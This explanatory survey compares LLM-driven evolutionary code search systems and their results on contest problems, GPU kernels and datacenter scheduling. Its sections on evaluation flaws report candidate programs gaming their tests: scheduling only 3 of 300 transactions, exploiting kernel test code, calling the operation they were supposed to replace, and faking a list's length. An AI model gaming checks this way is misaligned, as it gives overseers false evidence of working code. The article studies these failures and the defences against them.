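Evolution revises a program based on its test results and keeps an archive of other programs. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, compared these two methods on 40 programming-contest problems with no known exact solution. Each method had 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

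| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Write independent programs and keep the best | 96 | 1,426 |
| Evolve programs with an archive (ShinkaEvolve) | 27 | 1,402 |
| Work on one program for six rounds, then start afresh | 54 | 1,560 |

Independent sampling tested the most programs but never corrected any. ShinkaEvolve corrected its programs, but archived examples filled almost half of each prompt, so it could test far fewer within the token budget. Even with twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve scored 108 points less than one of the refinement methods with the original budget.

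Refinement had a smaller advantage with other models. It beat independent sampling by 78 points with GPT-5.2, and with Gemini 3 Flash all the methods scored too closely to rank. The $4 budget was also small. A diverse archive is meant to help when a search gets stuck, which is more likely after thousands of candidates than after 27.

Some results favor more elaborate searches. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes using language models to evolve programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Evolution kept finding better programs over 64 candidates, while independent prompting improved little after the first few. But both methods were given the same number of candidates, which favors evolution if its prompts are longer. CodeEvolve (2025), another open-source system, beat both ShinkaEvolve and a similar program, OpenEvolve, on six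 of nine problems with matched budgets. Its developers credit the combination of its parts rather than any single one.

A model can also improve the search program by rewriting it. Xu and colleagues cite AIDE², in which a stronger model revised a search program over 85 rounds. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of five dollars per problem, the reported score rose from 1,536 to 1,790. That is a large gain from changing only the search, although the limit excludes the cost of the rewriting, which took about eight days. By contrast, *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that a minimal loop did just as well as an agent that had to state a hypothesis and check its prediction after every experiment.

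### Why the comparisons disagree

Zeng and colleagues compared ten independent attempts with ten successive revisions on 100 GPU kernel tasks. With all three models tested, revision produced a working kernel for every task, while independent attempts succeeded on 75 to 90 tasks. But the independent attempts produced faster kernels on average, because revision often spent many rounds repairing one mediocre design.

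Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* that revision improved more kernels than sampling did. In their sampling method, the model wrote five kernels, then wrote a sixth after being shown all five results. They judged the sixth kernel instead of keeping the best of the five. A long prompt full of failed attempts may have made the sixth kernel worse.

Rankings also change with the size of the budget and how it is divided. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues found that, on one task, the method that looked worst in a single run did best when they ran each method 40 times and kept the top result. Most published comparisons use one budget, so they can't show which method would do best in a search as large as Google's.

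### What the search changes

A final score doesn't show whether a search found a new idea or only better numbers for an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined every edit in 121 runs of four evolutionary systems. Each run lasted 100 rounds and used one of 16 problems from mathematics and programming contests.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that added an outside library, made the code more efficient or changed its structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier from the same lineage of programs.

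Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numbers with a conventional optimizer, which needed only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best result of the entire evolutionary run. Google's compiler researchers similarly had AlphaEvolve write the logic and Vizier set the numbers. Tuning can't explain every gain. The scheduling rule in Borg has no adjustable numbers, so its advantage must come from the form of the formula.

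### How good does the model have to be?

A better model can make up for a simpler search. On ten of the contest problems, Xu and colleagues scored 1,381 by sampling independent programs from Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about $6 per problem. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 1,198 with step-by-step refinement, at about $11. But an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 1,879 with a much longer search, at about $100 per problem, so searching longer can also make up for an older model.

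The model that writes the best first answer isn't always the best one for a search. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models in evolutionary searches on eight tasks. A model's skill at solving a task without search explained only part of its final result, and models with similar skill often got very different final results. The successful models made frequent small improvements and stayed close to programs that already worked. Producing more unusual programs did not by itself predict success.

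A model's performance also depends on what it learned in training. Redko and colleagues asked models to write kernels in CUDA, the common language for Nvidia GPUs, and in a much rarer notation used inside the TVM compiler. In CUDA, five rounds of test feedback generally helped the models write correct kernels more often, but in the TVM notation the feedback made them do so less often. In one set of tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b went from 33% to 44% correct in CUDA but fell from 65% to 35% in the TVM notation. Unfamiliarity with the notation may not be the only cause, because the TVM tasks also differed in starting from a working program.

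The models had similar trouble with unusual input sizes. On standard sizes, those using the TVM notation did about as well as MetaSchedule, a conventional tuner that learns from each timing which versions to try next. On smaller, less common sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65–71% of cases. In CUDA kernels, the models also used the same few block sizes regardless of matrix size, which made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than necessary.

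This is a reason to have a model write a tiling rule and then measure the rule's speed, as Google did, rather than trust the model's guess for each shape. It also suggests that companies with unusual chips need more than a strong general model. Similarly, Gemini 3 Flash needed TPU documentation to write many correct TPU kernels.

The scheduling rule, which almost certainly came from models older than Gemini 2.0, shows that the newest model isn't always necessary. Many companies can now use far stronger models, so the model is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a similar task.

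### The search finds whatever the test leaves out

Oved and colleagues used a task in which a program had to schedule 300 transactions as efficiently as possible. The best candidate scored five times as high as independent sampling because it scheduled only three of the transactions. The test measured speed but didn't check that the schedule included every transaction. When Oved and colleagues added that check, the lead over independent sampling fell to 2%.

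A long search makes such failures likely even when each one is rare. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a search that tests 5,000 candidates has more than a 99% chance of producing at least one that does. If the exploit gives a high score, that candidate becomes a parent and its descendants inherit the exploit. In the worst transaction run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit.

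Sakana AI ran into this problem in February 2025, when it announced a system for writing GPU kernels and advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels benefited from flaws in the test code and did not do the required work. Sakana acknowledged the problem, strengthened the test and corrected its figures. Zeng and colleagues, citing a paper from later that year, list an average speedup of 1.36 times for the system on a standard set of kernels.

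Developers can design an evaluator to block the tricks they know about. *Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes models that passed a kernel-writing test by calling the PyTorch operation they were supposed to replace. The evaluator now checks that the new kernel actually runs. The researchers still had to find other cases by hand, in which a model rewrote something trivial, such as an addition, and passed every check without producing anything useful.

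A candidate can also do well on the test cases without cheating but fail on new ones. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private tests that the search had not used. On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

The rules found in Google's two best-known searches could not skip the required work, and Google DeepMind tested both on unseen data, so the gains were unlikely to come from shortcuts or overfitting. These precautions probably did more to make the gains reliable than any feature of the evolutionary database.

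### Noisy measurements

The same kernel takes a slightly different time on every run. This variation matters more in a search than in a single comparison, because the search keeps whichever candidate looks fastest. Suppose it times 1,000 equally fast kernels once each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5%. The fastest measured time will typically be about 16% below that kernel's true time. With a standard deviation of 1%, the gap would be about 3%.

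If a kernel wins because of a timing error, timing it again exposes the error but doesn't recover the better kernels that the search has already discarded. Du and colleagues point out that such errors compound, because a kernel that only appeared fast becomes the parent of later ones. The problem is worst for small inputs, since much of the measured time is spent starting the kernel rather than running it.

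Du and colleagues reduce timing noise by running each kernel a few times before timing it, then averaging many measurements and dropping the outliers. They also use CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that makes startup delays more consistent by launching a recorded series of GPU operations together. These measures kept timing fluctuations within 1%.

Noise affects other scores too. Gideoni and colleagues examined searches for better ways to prompt a model to solve competition mathematics. When they tested the winning designs ten times instead of three, the accuracies were lower than in the search. All of the original winners did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Gideoni and colleagues recommend staged tests like AlphaEvolve's, and estimate that giving only the top fifth of candidates the longer test costs half as much as giving it to all of them.

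### From a fast kernel to a fast model

Even an accurate timing of a kernel can be misleading if the kernel behaves differently inside the full program, as in the image-recognition example from the section on Gemini's kernel. Zeng and colleagues built LLM4LLM to avoid this problem. It first measures where a real model spends its time, then searches for faster versions of those parts. It screens candidates with isolated tests, but a candidate passes the final test only if the whole model runs faster by a set minimum.

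Across ten language-model workloads, LLM4LLM's accepted changes made the models on average 3.91 times as fast on Nvidia's A100 chip and 6.98 times as fast on the newer H100. Results ranged from 1.24 times for one model on the A100 to more than 32 times for another on the H100. The averages are unusually good for complete models, but the comparison was with PyTorch's ordinary execution rather than the best available software. Against expert-written attention kernels, LLM4LLM was competitive only in some settings.

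Testing every candidate this way would be too slow for a large model, so the search score will inevitably differ somewhat from the real benefit. Google accepted the same compromise when it searched for scheduling rules in a simulator and measured their effect on the fleet only after the rollout.

### The work of stating the problem

How people formulate a problem can matter more than which search method they use. Gideoni and colleagues took a mathematical bound that AlphaEvolve had improved from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better) and reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then all reached 0.3482, a far bigger improvement than any search had made with the old formulation.

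Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve found its best known arrangement of packed circles in all three runs when the prompt included expert advice, but in only one of three when it gave just a basic description of the problem. If two companies report different results, the cause may be what their experts wrote in the prompt.

The mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues studied needed many attempts to state their problems well, and averaged about 200 experiments each. They typically ran several short experiments, correcting the setup after each one, before starting a search that lasted days. Google DeepMind's own experts had spent months learning which formulations suited AlphaEvolve.

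One participant was looking for a construction that used as few flat surfaces, or hyperplanes, as possible. The score counted only whole hyperplanes, so most changes left it the same and gave the search no direction. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested partial credit for five hyperplanes that almost completed the construction. The participant warned that a construction that is 99% complete can be very different from a complete one. They discussed a high penalty for anything missing, so that the search could pass through incomplete constructions but complete ones would still score higher.

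AlphaEvolve also often exploited loopholes in the evaluator. In one experiment, it created a new type of list that reported a false length. "It takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes," one mathematician told the researchers. Infrastructure is easier to measure, but engineers still have to decide which workloads to include and how to weigh processors against memory.

### Can models build their own tests?

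Language models already do part of this work. The drafting assistant in the mathematicians' interface let people who rarely wrote code set up experiments. A second model looked for known loopholes before the search began and caught common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the searches. The assistant also sometimes destroyed "the rest of the evaluation code" when one participant asked it to change a single function.

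Tests are easier to automate when a trusted program already exists. LLM4LLM records the inputs and outputs of a working model and uses them to check each new kernel, so nobody has to write the expected outputs by hand. The same approach would suit much of a data center's software, where the goal is to do an existing job faster. It wouldn't help as much with a scheduler, because a better schedule differs from the old one and someone has to decide what makes it better.

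## Can rivals copy the method?

Other programmers have already copied much of AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind described the search well enough for them to build working versions, but withheld most of what connects the search to Google's own machines.

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The search loop, an example prompt and the format for proposing changes | The production code and the settings of the program database |
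| Scheduling in Borg | The winning rule, in full | The rule it replaced, the simulator and the records of past workloads |
| Gemini's matrix-multiplication kernel | How the search scored tiling rules | The winning rule and the matrix shapes |
| TPU circuit | A short description of the change | The Verilog code |

In the week of the announcement, VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaEvolve* advised companies on how to build or buy a comparable system. It said the concept behind the architecture was not new, and that Google's achievement was building a system that could keep many models and tests running at once.

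### Open-source versions

OpenEvolve follows Google's published design closely, while ShinkaEvolve is designed to need fewer candidate programs. ThetaEvolve uses reinforcement learning to keep training a small language model on the problem. CodeEvolve comes from researchers at the Brazilian company Inter&Co and two universities.

A standard test for these systems is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. *CodeEvolve* gives these results:

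| System | Language model | Best total of the radii |
|---|---|---|
| CodeEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.63598 |
| ThetaEvolve | A version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters | 2.63598 |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 2.63586 |
| OpenEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.62450 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.61551 |

CodeEvolve's developers ran OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with the same model and budget as their own system. Neither reached AlphaEvolve's published score on any of nine mathematical problems. But Sakana AI reports that its ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve at circle packing, so the model and setup probably matter as much as the search program.

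With its best setup for each problem, CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of the nine. It won by less than 0.1% each time and lost by between 0.2% and about 8%. Its developers also had an advantage over Google DeepMind, because they knew from the start which scores were possible.

CodeEvolve's best runs were cheap, costing $2 to $27 each with Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download, and $17 to $77 with Gemini 2.5. Most finished within a day, though the slowest took 54 hours. These figures leave out the less successful runs and the work of developing CodeEvolve, so the full cost was higher.

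A rival doesn't need Gemini either. On the 32-circle version of the problem, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's score with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, without changing its settings.

Finding good settings took some work, because Google DeepMind had not published its own. In one experiment on the 32-circle problem, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve only when each island exchanged programs with two neighbors. It fell short when all the islands exchanged programs with one another and when none did. CodeEvolve's developers have published their settings, so others can skip this trial and error.

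All nine problems come from geometry or mathematical analysis, and in the matched comparison each candidate had about a minute to run. They provide little evidence about searches in which one test takes hours on an accelerator.

### Results on computing problems

Better evidence about infrastructure comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, extended their group's earlier paper, *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), to ten problems in computer systems. They tried OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, in which the language model describes what went wrong before it revises a program. They ran each system for 100 rounds with GPT-5 and again with Gemini 3 Pro, and repeated every search three times.

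The table shows seven of the ten problems. Where it gives a range, the paper reports different figures in different places.

| Problem | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing jobs by a deadline on cheap cloud machines that can disappear | Best published policy | 6–7% better on average |
| The same, with machines in several regions | The group's own extension of that policy | 17–26% lower cost |
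| Choosing which GPUs should run which AI models | Published method | 20.9% lower cost |
| Balancing an AI model's work across GPUs | An AI laboratory's private program | Same balance, calculated 13 times as fast |
| Ordering database transactions known in advance | A simple heuristic | 34–60% better |
| Controlling network congestion in a data center | Published method | 49% shorter queues, similar throughput |
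| Moving data between clouds cheaply | Published method | None |

No search took more than about eight hours or cost more than $30.

The load-balancing problem arises in mixture-of-experts language models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. If several popular experts share a GPU, the other GPUs have to wait for it. The company running the model therefore moves experts between GPUs as demand shifts, and needs a program to decide where each one goes.

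An open-source program from the Chinese developer DeepSeek took 693 milliseconds to assign experts to GPUs, because it placed them one by one, each on the GPU with the lightest load. The private program took 19.5 milliseconds. ShinkaEvolve found a program that took 1.51 milliseconds. It sorts the experts from busiest to quietest and deals them out in a zigzag. Suppose eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first four go to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next four go to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1, so every GPU ends up with a load of 9. Because the pattern is fixed, the program can calculate all the placements at once.

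This saves 18 milliseconds per rebalancing compared with the private program. As with Gemini's kernel, the effect on the whole system depends on the step's share of the total time, which Cheng and colleagues did not report for this case.

The deadline problem is closer to Google's scheduling work. Cloud companies sell spare machines at 60–90% below the normal price but can take them back at any moment. The best published policy tries to keep each job on a steady schedule, so a 10-hour job with a 20-hour deadline should have done four hours of work after eight hours. It uses every cheap machine it can get, even one that will soon be taken back, and each switch wastes time on setup. The evolved policy tracks how long cheap machines have been lasting. If the deadline is far enough away, it can wait for a more stable machine.

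Only GEPA found a better policy than the published one for this problem on average. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both did worse, whichever model they used. A company that tried only one of those two tools could easily have concluded that the published policy couldn't be improved.

The test of the winning policy was also weaker than Google's. GEPA searched on a 30% sample of the recorded workloads, and the final score covered the full set, including that sample. All the gains for deadlines and load balancing come from simulators, whereas Google measured its scheduling rule on the live fleet.

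The low costs also depend on work others had already done. For the deadline problem, Cheng and colleagues reused the simulator from the original research paper, and a simulator for load balancing took only 168 lines of code. The costs exclude setup time, which they estimate at a few hours to a few days per problem. In their survey of more than 30 systems researchers, designing and testing solutions made up about 40% of a project. The tools speed up that part, but not choosing the problem or building the simulator. Cheng and colleagues consider it difficult to build a cheap, accurate simulator of something as complex as a database or an operating system.

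### Buying the search from Google

A company can also rent AlphaEvolve. Customers score the candidate programs on their own machines, so their test data can stay private. But they have to give Google's models the starting program, so an AI developer that wanted a faster training kernel would have to show the kernel to a competitor.

The service is also more limited than the system Google DeepMind described. Google Cloud offers only Gemini models and recommends stopping any test after 30 minutes. Google DeepMind considered it practical to use 100 hours of computing per candidate, and fitting that into 30 minutes would take at least 200 machines.

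*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), the launch post, collects results from early customers. Klarna, the payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the throughput of one of its largest machine-learning training pipelines and improve the quality of the model. The search tested nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, about one every five minutes.

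Klarna trains its models on billions of payment events, according to Google Cloud's *Rex Lin*, a profile of the data scientist who led the project. Financial regulation requires the company to be able to reproduce its results exactly. This rules out some ways of speeding up training, such as letting processors add numbers in whatever order they finish, which can change the rounding from one run to the next. Klarna's gain is much larger than Gemini's 1%, but the post doesn't give the pipeline's efficiency before the search.

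Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States used AlphaEvolve to write kernels for Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD GPUs. The evaluator ran each candidate on Frontier and also checked its accuracy, because these kernels do some of their arithmetic with fewer digits to save time. The laboratory did not report a speedup, and one of its computer scientists called the work "an encouraging first step". The project still shows that the search can run in Google's cloud while the tests run on another organization's hardware, with chips Google did not design.

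Another customer, Pebble, worked on a tool from Nvidia that predicts how quickly GPUs will serve a language model. AlphaEvolve cut the tool's prediction errors by 56%. Better predictions help engineers choose a good configuration, but the post gives no figure for how much faster the models then ran.

InfoQ points out that all these results come from Google or its customers, without independent benchmarks. Companies whose searches failed have little reason to appear in a launch post, so the published cases don't show what a typical customer gains.

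#### Price and terms

The launch post gives no price. Customers pay for each candidate the service generates, according to Google's tutorial, which doesn't list the rate. They also pay for the machines that run the tests, and they need a license for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for businesses. Google later added a pay-as-you-go version of that platform without a base subscription, according to eWeek's *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock*.

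Google's terms may be a bigger obstacle for its competitors. ConductAtlas, a website that analyzes companies' terms, interprets Google's general terms of service as prohibiting the use of Google's AI-generated content to develop machine-learning models outside Google, but notes that the terms don't define this content precisely. Depending on how broadly the terms are read, the ban could cover a training kernel that AlphaEvolve wrote, or only training a model on Gemini's answers. It may not apply to AlphaEvolve customers, because Google Cloud has its own service terms.

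Google allows some model development with AlphaEvolve, since it advertises Klarna's results. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, a guide to example experiments, also shows customers how to search for better settings when adapting Gemma, one of Google's smaller language models. But neither example involves a company that competes with Gemini, and such a company would need its lawyers to confirm that it may use the service on its training code. OpenAI or Anthropic could avoid this legal question by running an open-source search with its own models.

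### Why less-tuned code gains more

The speedup from a search depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The zigzag program for load balancing was 13 times as fast as the AI laboratory's private version but about 460 times as fast as DeepSeek's. A company that started from DeepSeek's code could advertise the larger number, although it would end up with the same program as the laboratory.

Compilers show the same pattern. Slides from LLVM (2025) describe using AlphaEvolve to search for inlining rules. Its first rules produced programs 33% slower than those from the engineers' rules, and its final rules produced programs that were still 0.2% slower. AlphaEvolve's rules did 7% better than handwritten ones on a newer technique, which rearranges a neural network's calculations into a more efficient equivalent form, but that result was preliminary and based on estimated efficiency.

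The slides also describe a contest on dividing AI models among several chips. AlphaEvolve's result would have placed fourth among 20 teams.

A rival could therefore report a much larger percentage speedup than Google and still be behind. Suppose a calculation takes Google 100 seconds and a rival 200 seconds on the same chip. If automated search makes Google's code 1.23 times as fast and the rival's twice as fast, the calculation then takes Google about 81 seconds and the rival 100, which was Google's time before the search.

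Well-tuned code can still be improved. FM Logistic, a warehouse operator, shortened its picking routes by 10.4% after it had already optimized them. But "already optimized" may be a looser standard for routes than for kernels, because a company can tune its routes for years without knowing how far they are from the best possible ones, while kernel engineers can compare their code with the chip's peak speed.

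### What transfers to another company

The method is easy to copy. A company can download a search program, connect it to almost any strong language model and run a small search for less than $100.

A program that AlphaEvolve has found is even easier to copy, but copying it may not help. Any company could add Google's scheduling rule to its own scheduler in an afternoon. Suppose the company has ten empty machines, each with room for eight small jobs with balanced needs. When ten such jobs arrive, the rule puts one on each machine, which leaves no machine empty for a large job. Best fit would use two machines and leave eight empty.

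A company whose jobs are more uniform than Google's could lose capacity by adopting the rule. The rule also doesn't account for accelerators, which are the scarce resource for most AI developers.

In experiments on a simpler packing problem, which of two rules worked better depended on bin capacity. CodeEvolve's developers compared a rule from their system with one from an earlier system, Evolution of Heuristics, on 5,000 items that had to be packed as they arrived. With bins of capacity 100, CodeEvolve's rule needed 3.2% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 0.8% more for the older rule. With bins of capacity 500, CodeEvolve's rule did better, needing 0.2% more than the minimum compared with 0.8%. A company choosing between them would have to test both on its own bins.

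Tiling rules also depend on the chip. If Google published its rule, a company that rents the same TPUs for similar multiplications might benefit, but one using Nvidia's GPUs would need a different rule. The zigzag program should be easier for rivals to reuse, because it suits any mixture-of-experts model whose experts have to share GPUs.

The evaluator hardly transfers to other companies. Even if Google released its simulator and workload records, a rival that used them would get a rule suited to Google's jobs and machines. To find a good rule for its own fleet, the rival would need its own simulator and records.

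A large company can copy the method because it already keeps records of its computing jobs and employs people who know where the waste is. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), for example, describes an in-house system that raised one advertising model's inference throughput by more than 60%. A start-up that rents its chips can time its own kernels, but the cloud company decides which physical machines the start-up's jobs share with other customers, and only the cloud company has the records needed to improve that decision.

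## What have other AI developers gained in their own systems?

KernelEvolve, Meta's in-house system, is the best-documented counterpart to AlphaEvolve's work on kernels. Meta uses more than 1,500 models to choose which advertisements to show. These models run on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), a chip Meta designs itself. Each kind of chip needs its own kernels, so Meta needs thousands of versions.

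Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize one kernel for one kind of chip. At that rate, one expert would need roughly 40 to 150 years to optimize a thousand kernels. Google's experts could concentrate on a few kernels that are very important for Gemini, but Meta has far more kernels than its experts can tune by hand.

A missing kernel can cause more delay than a slow one. Before an advertising model makes a prediction, more than 200 kinds of small operation prepare its data, for example by converting a page's ID into a position in a table. If an accelerator lacks a kernel for one of them, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to a system that must respond in less than 100 milliseconds.

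### How KernelEvolve searches

KernelEvolve arranges its candidates in a tree. The root is the original program, usually written in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. A language model creates each new branch by changing an earlier version. Each candidate's score is the PyTorch version's running time divided by the candidate's, or zero if the candidate gives wrong results.

Engineers can set the search to always expand the best kernel so far or to keep a varied population, as AlphaEvolve does. They can also use Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly follows the best branches but sometimes tries ones it has rarely explored. The prompt can include the parent kernel's history, the results of other versions with the same parent, or both. Engineers can also leave out all history to give the model a fresh start when a search is stuck.

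KernelEvolve also retrieves documents about the chip from Meta's collection of more than 100, which covers rules that every kernel must obey, general optimization advice, and the details of each accelerator. These documents matter most for MTIA, because public language models were trained on almost no code for it. For example, they describe how neighboring parts of the chip can pass data to each other, which works differently in GPU code.

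Profiling tools help determine which documents to retrieve. They measure where a kernel spends its time, so the model receives information on why a candidate is slow as well as how slow it is. If an Nvidia kernel is waiting for data from memory, the next prompt can include documents on faster ways to move that data. If the code does not compile, the prompt can include debugging advice.

Meta runs the language-model part of the search on ordinary processors and sends finished candidates to a shared pool of accelerators for testing. Otherwise, each search would occupy an accelerator for 8 to 12 minutes per candidate and leave it mostly idle. The search can use Meta's own models or ones rented from competitors, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

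Later searches can also build on earlier ones. A search for a new kind of matrix multiplication can start from the best kernel that KernelEvolve found for a similar one. Meta also uses the search records to train smaller models that specialize in writing kernels, with the measured speed as the reward. Google DeepMind proposed a similar form of distillation for AlphaEvolve. Meta calls the result a "virtuous cycle" but gives no figure for how much one search improves the next, so its loop gain is as uncertain as Google's.

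### Correct everywhere, but not always faster

Meta tested KernelEvolve with 160 basic operations, such as addition and division, on Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI350 and the third version of MTIA. KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations, meaning their results matched PyTorch's within a small tolerance. It also solved all 250 tasks in KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing problems from Stanford University.

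Not every correct kernel was useful. Meta shows the searches for six of the basic operations, and only four produced a kernel faster than PyTorch's. The best kernel for addition ran at 0.70 times PyTorch's speed. Simple operations leave little room for improvement, so these tests mainly show that KernelEvolve can supply missing kernels.

On production workloads, the kernels were 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. The smallest gain was in a step that retrieves candidate advertisements, and the largest was in a training operation on MTIA. One kernel with a gain between these performs a convolution, which slides a small window along a user's history of clicks and views and condenses it into a shorter summary.

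PyTorch ran five kernels for this operation on an H100, and three of them only rearranged data for the one that did the main calculation. KernelEvolve found a two-kernel version that works on the data in its existing order. Over 300 steps, the search made the kernel about 3.4 times as fast as its early versions.

Engineers already had a partial remedy, which was to present the history to PyTorch as if it were an image. Chip makers have tuned their image code carefully, so this workaround is faster than the ordinary method. Meta compared its kernels with both:

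| Chip | Speed relative to ordinary PyTorch | Speed relative to the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 times | 1.35 times |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 times | 1.62 times |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 times | 1.25 times |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 times | 1.06 times |
| MTIA, third version | 6.54 times | 4.71 times |

On the MI350, the speedup falls from 2.54 times to 6% when measured against the better baseline. The gains are largest on MTIA because its software is the least mature.

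The kernel is also specialized for the input sizes in Meta's models. It ran at half the speed of the workaround on one much larger size that the search had not targeted. Meta avoids such slowdowns by checking the input size first and using the standard library when that is faster.

### Why 17 times and 23% are not comparable

As with the load-balancing program, the size of a speedup depends on the starting code, and a PyTorch baseline is usually much less efficient than the experts' rule against which Google measured its 23% speedup. Suppose an operation takes 100 microseconds in ordinary PyTorch, 60 after a compiler has optimized it and 40 after an expert has tuned it. A new version that takes 32.5 microseconds is 3.1 times as fast as the ordinary version, 1.8 times as fast as the compiled one and 23% faster than the expert's.

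Published results show a similar gap. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary system from the chip maker Intel whose kernels were on average 2.3 times as fast as the baseline on KernelBench. The paper also cites CUDA-L2, a language model trained to write matrix multiplications, whose code beat Nvidia's expert-tuned library by 11%. The 11% is much more comparable to Google's 23%, although it comes from a different operation and chip.

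The PyTorch baseline can be especially slow on a new chip. One of Meta's data-preparation kernels was up to 4.07 times as fast as PyTorch on the second version of MTIA, where PyTorch lacked several of the required operations and had to send the work back to an ordinary processor. The speedup therefore reflects the missing software more than the quality of the new kernel.

Speedups can also shrink in end-to-end tests. Another of Meta's kernels, which shortens each user's history to a fixed number of events, was 9.8 times as fast as PyTorch in one production setting but only twice as fast end to end.

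### What the kernels did for whole models

Meta's results for complete models are the best comparison for Google's 1%. Throughput for its Andromeda advertising model rose 60% on Nvidia GPUs, over a strong baseline that already used compiler optimization and the chip makers' libraries. That cuts the machine time for each prediction by about 38%.

Meta reports that KernelEvolve raised the training throughput of an advertising model on MTIA by more than 25%. If that gain held for a whole training run, it would cut training time by at least 20%, compared with 1% for Gemini. Several differences could explain the gap. Google's figure covers one kernel that took up about 5% of training time, while KernelEvolve wrote several kernels for Meta's model. Google has also tuned its TPU software for many more years than Meta has tuned its software for MTIA. Meta does not describe the code it started from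 or say how long it measured the improvement.

These results cover two of more than 1,500 models, and Meta probably chose those two because their results were good. It has not published an average gain for all its models or the share of its fleet's compute that it saved, so there is no Meta figure comparable to Google's 0.7%.

The reduction in engineering time, from weeks to hours, is also an estimate. Meta compares how long a search takes with how long an expert would need, and doesn't count the time spent writing the documents or building the test system. But Meta can spread that work over thousands of kernels. When a new chip arrives, engineers mostly have to add documents about it instead of rewriting each kernel by hand.

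### OpenAI's savings in serving its models

OpenAI's published savings are in inference. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels the company uses to answer users' requests. These rewrites and the model's other kernel improvements cut the total cost of serving by 20%. OpenAI had trained the model to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two programming languages it maintains, and built a tool to help find numerical errors in the results.

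The 20% figure is stronger evidence than a speedup over PyTorch because the baseline was OpenAI's own production system, which already served a very large number of users. It also covers the whole cost of serving rather than one kernel. But OpenAI has not explained how it calculated the figure, how much of the work its engineers did, or what the search cost.

GPT-5.6 Sol also improved a technique called speculative decoding. A language model normally produces its answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the model for each token. In speculative decoding, a much smaller draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The more guesses are right, the fewer passes the large model needs.

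The model ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model. It also started and supervised the draft model's training, and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The new draft model increased token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. This goes beyond kernel tuning because it involved designing and training a neural network, but the network was small and the saving was again in inference.

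OpenAI had reported a related gain for the earlier GPT-5.5. According to Natural 20's newsletter *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been*, that model analyzed weeks of traffic and wrote new heuristics for dividing requests among GPUs, which raised token-generation speed by more than 20%. Like AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg, these heuristics decide where work should run. The percentages differ so much partly because OpenAI's covers one kind of work on accelerators, while Google's covers its entire fleet.

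Such gains don't always give users faster answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported that the model took the same time per token as GPT-5.4, although more capable models are often slower to serve. Better software may have prevented a slowdown.

Savings in inference can still help with training if a company moves the freed chips to training. Suppose half of a developer's compute goes to answering requests. Cutting that half by 20% would free 10% of all its compute, far more than a 1% saving on training runs. OpenAI has not published what it did with the freed capacity, and with demand growing faster than supply, it may have used all of it to serve more requests.

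### Anthropic's training test

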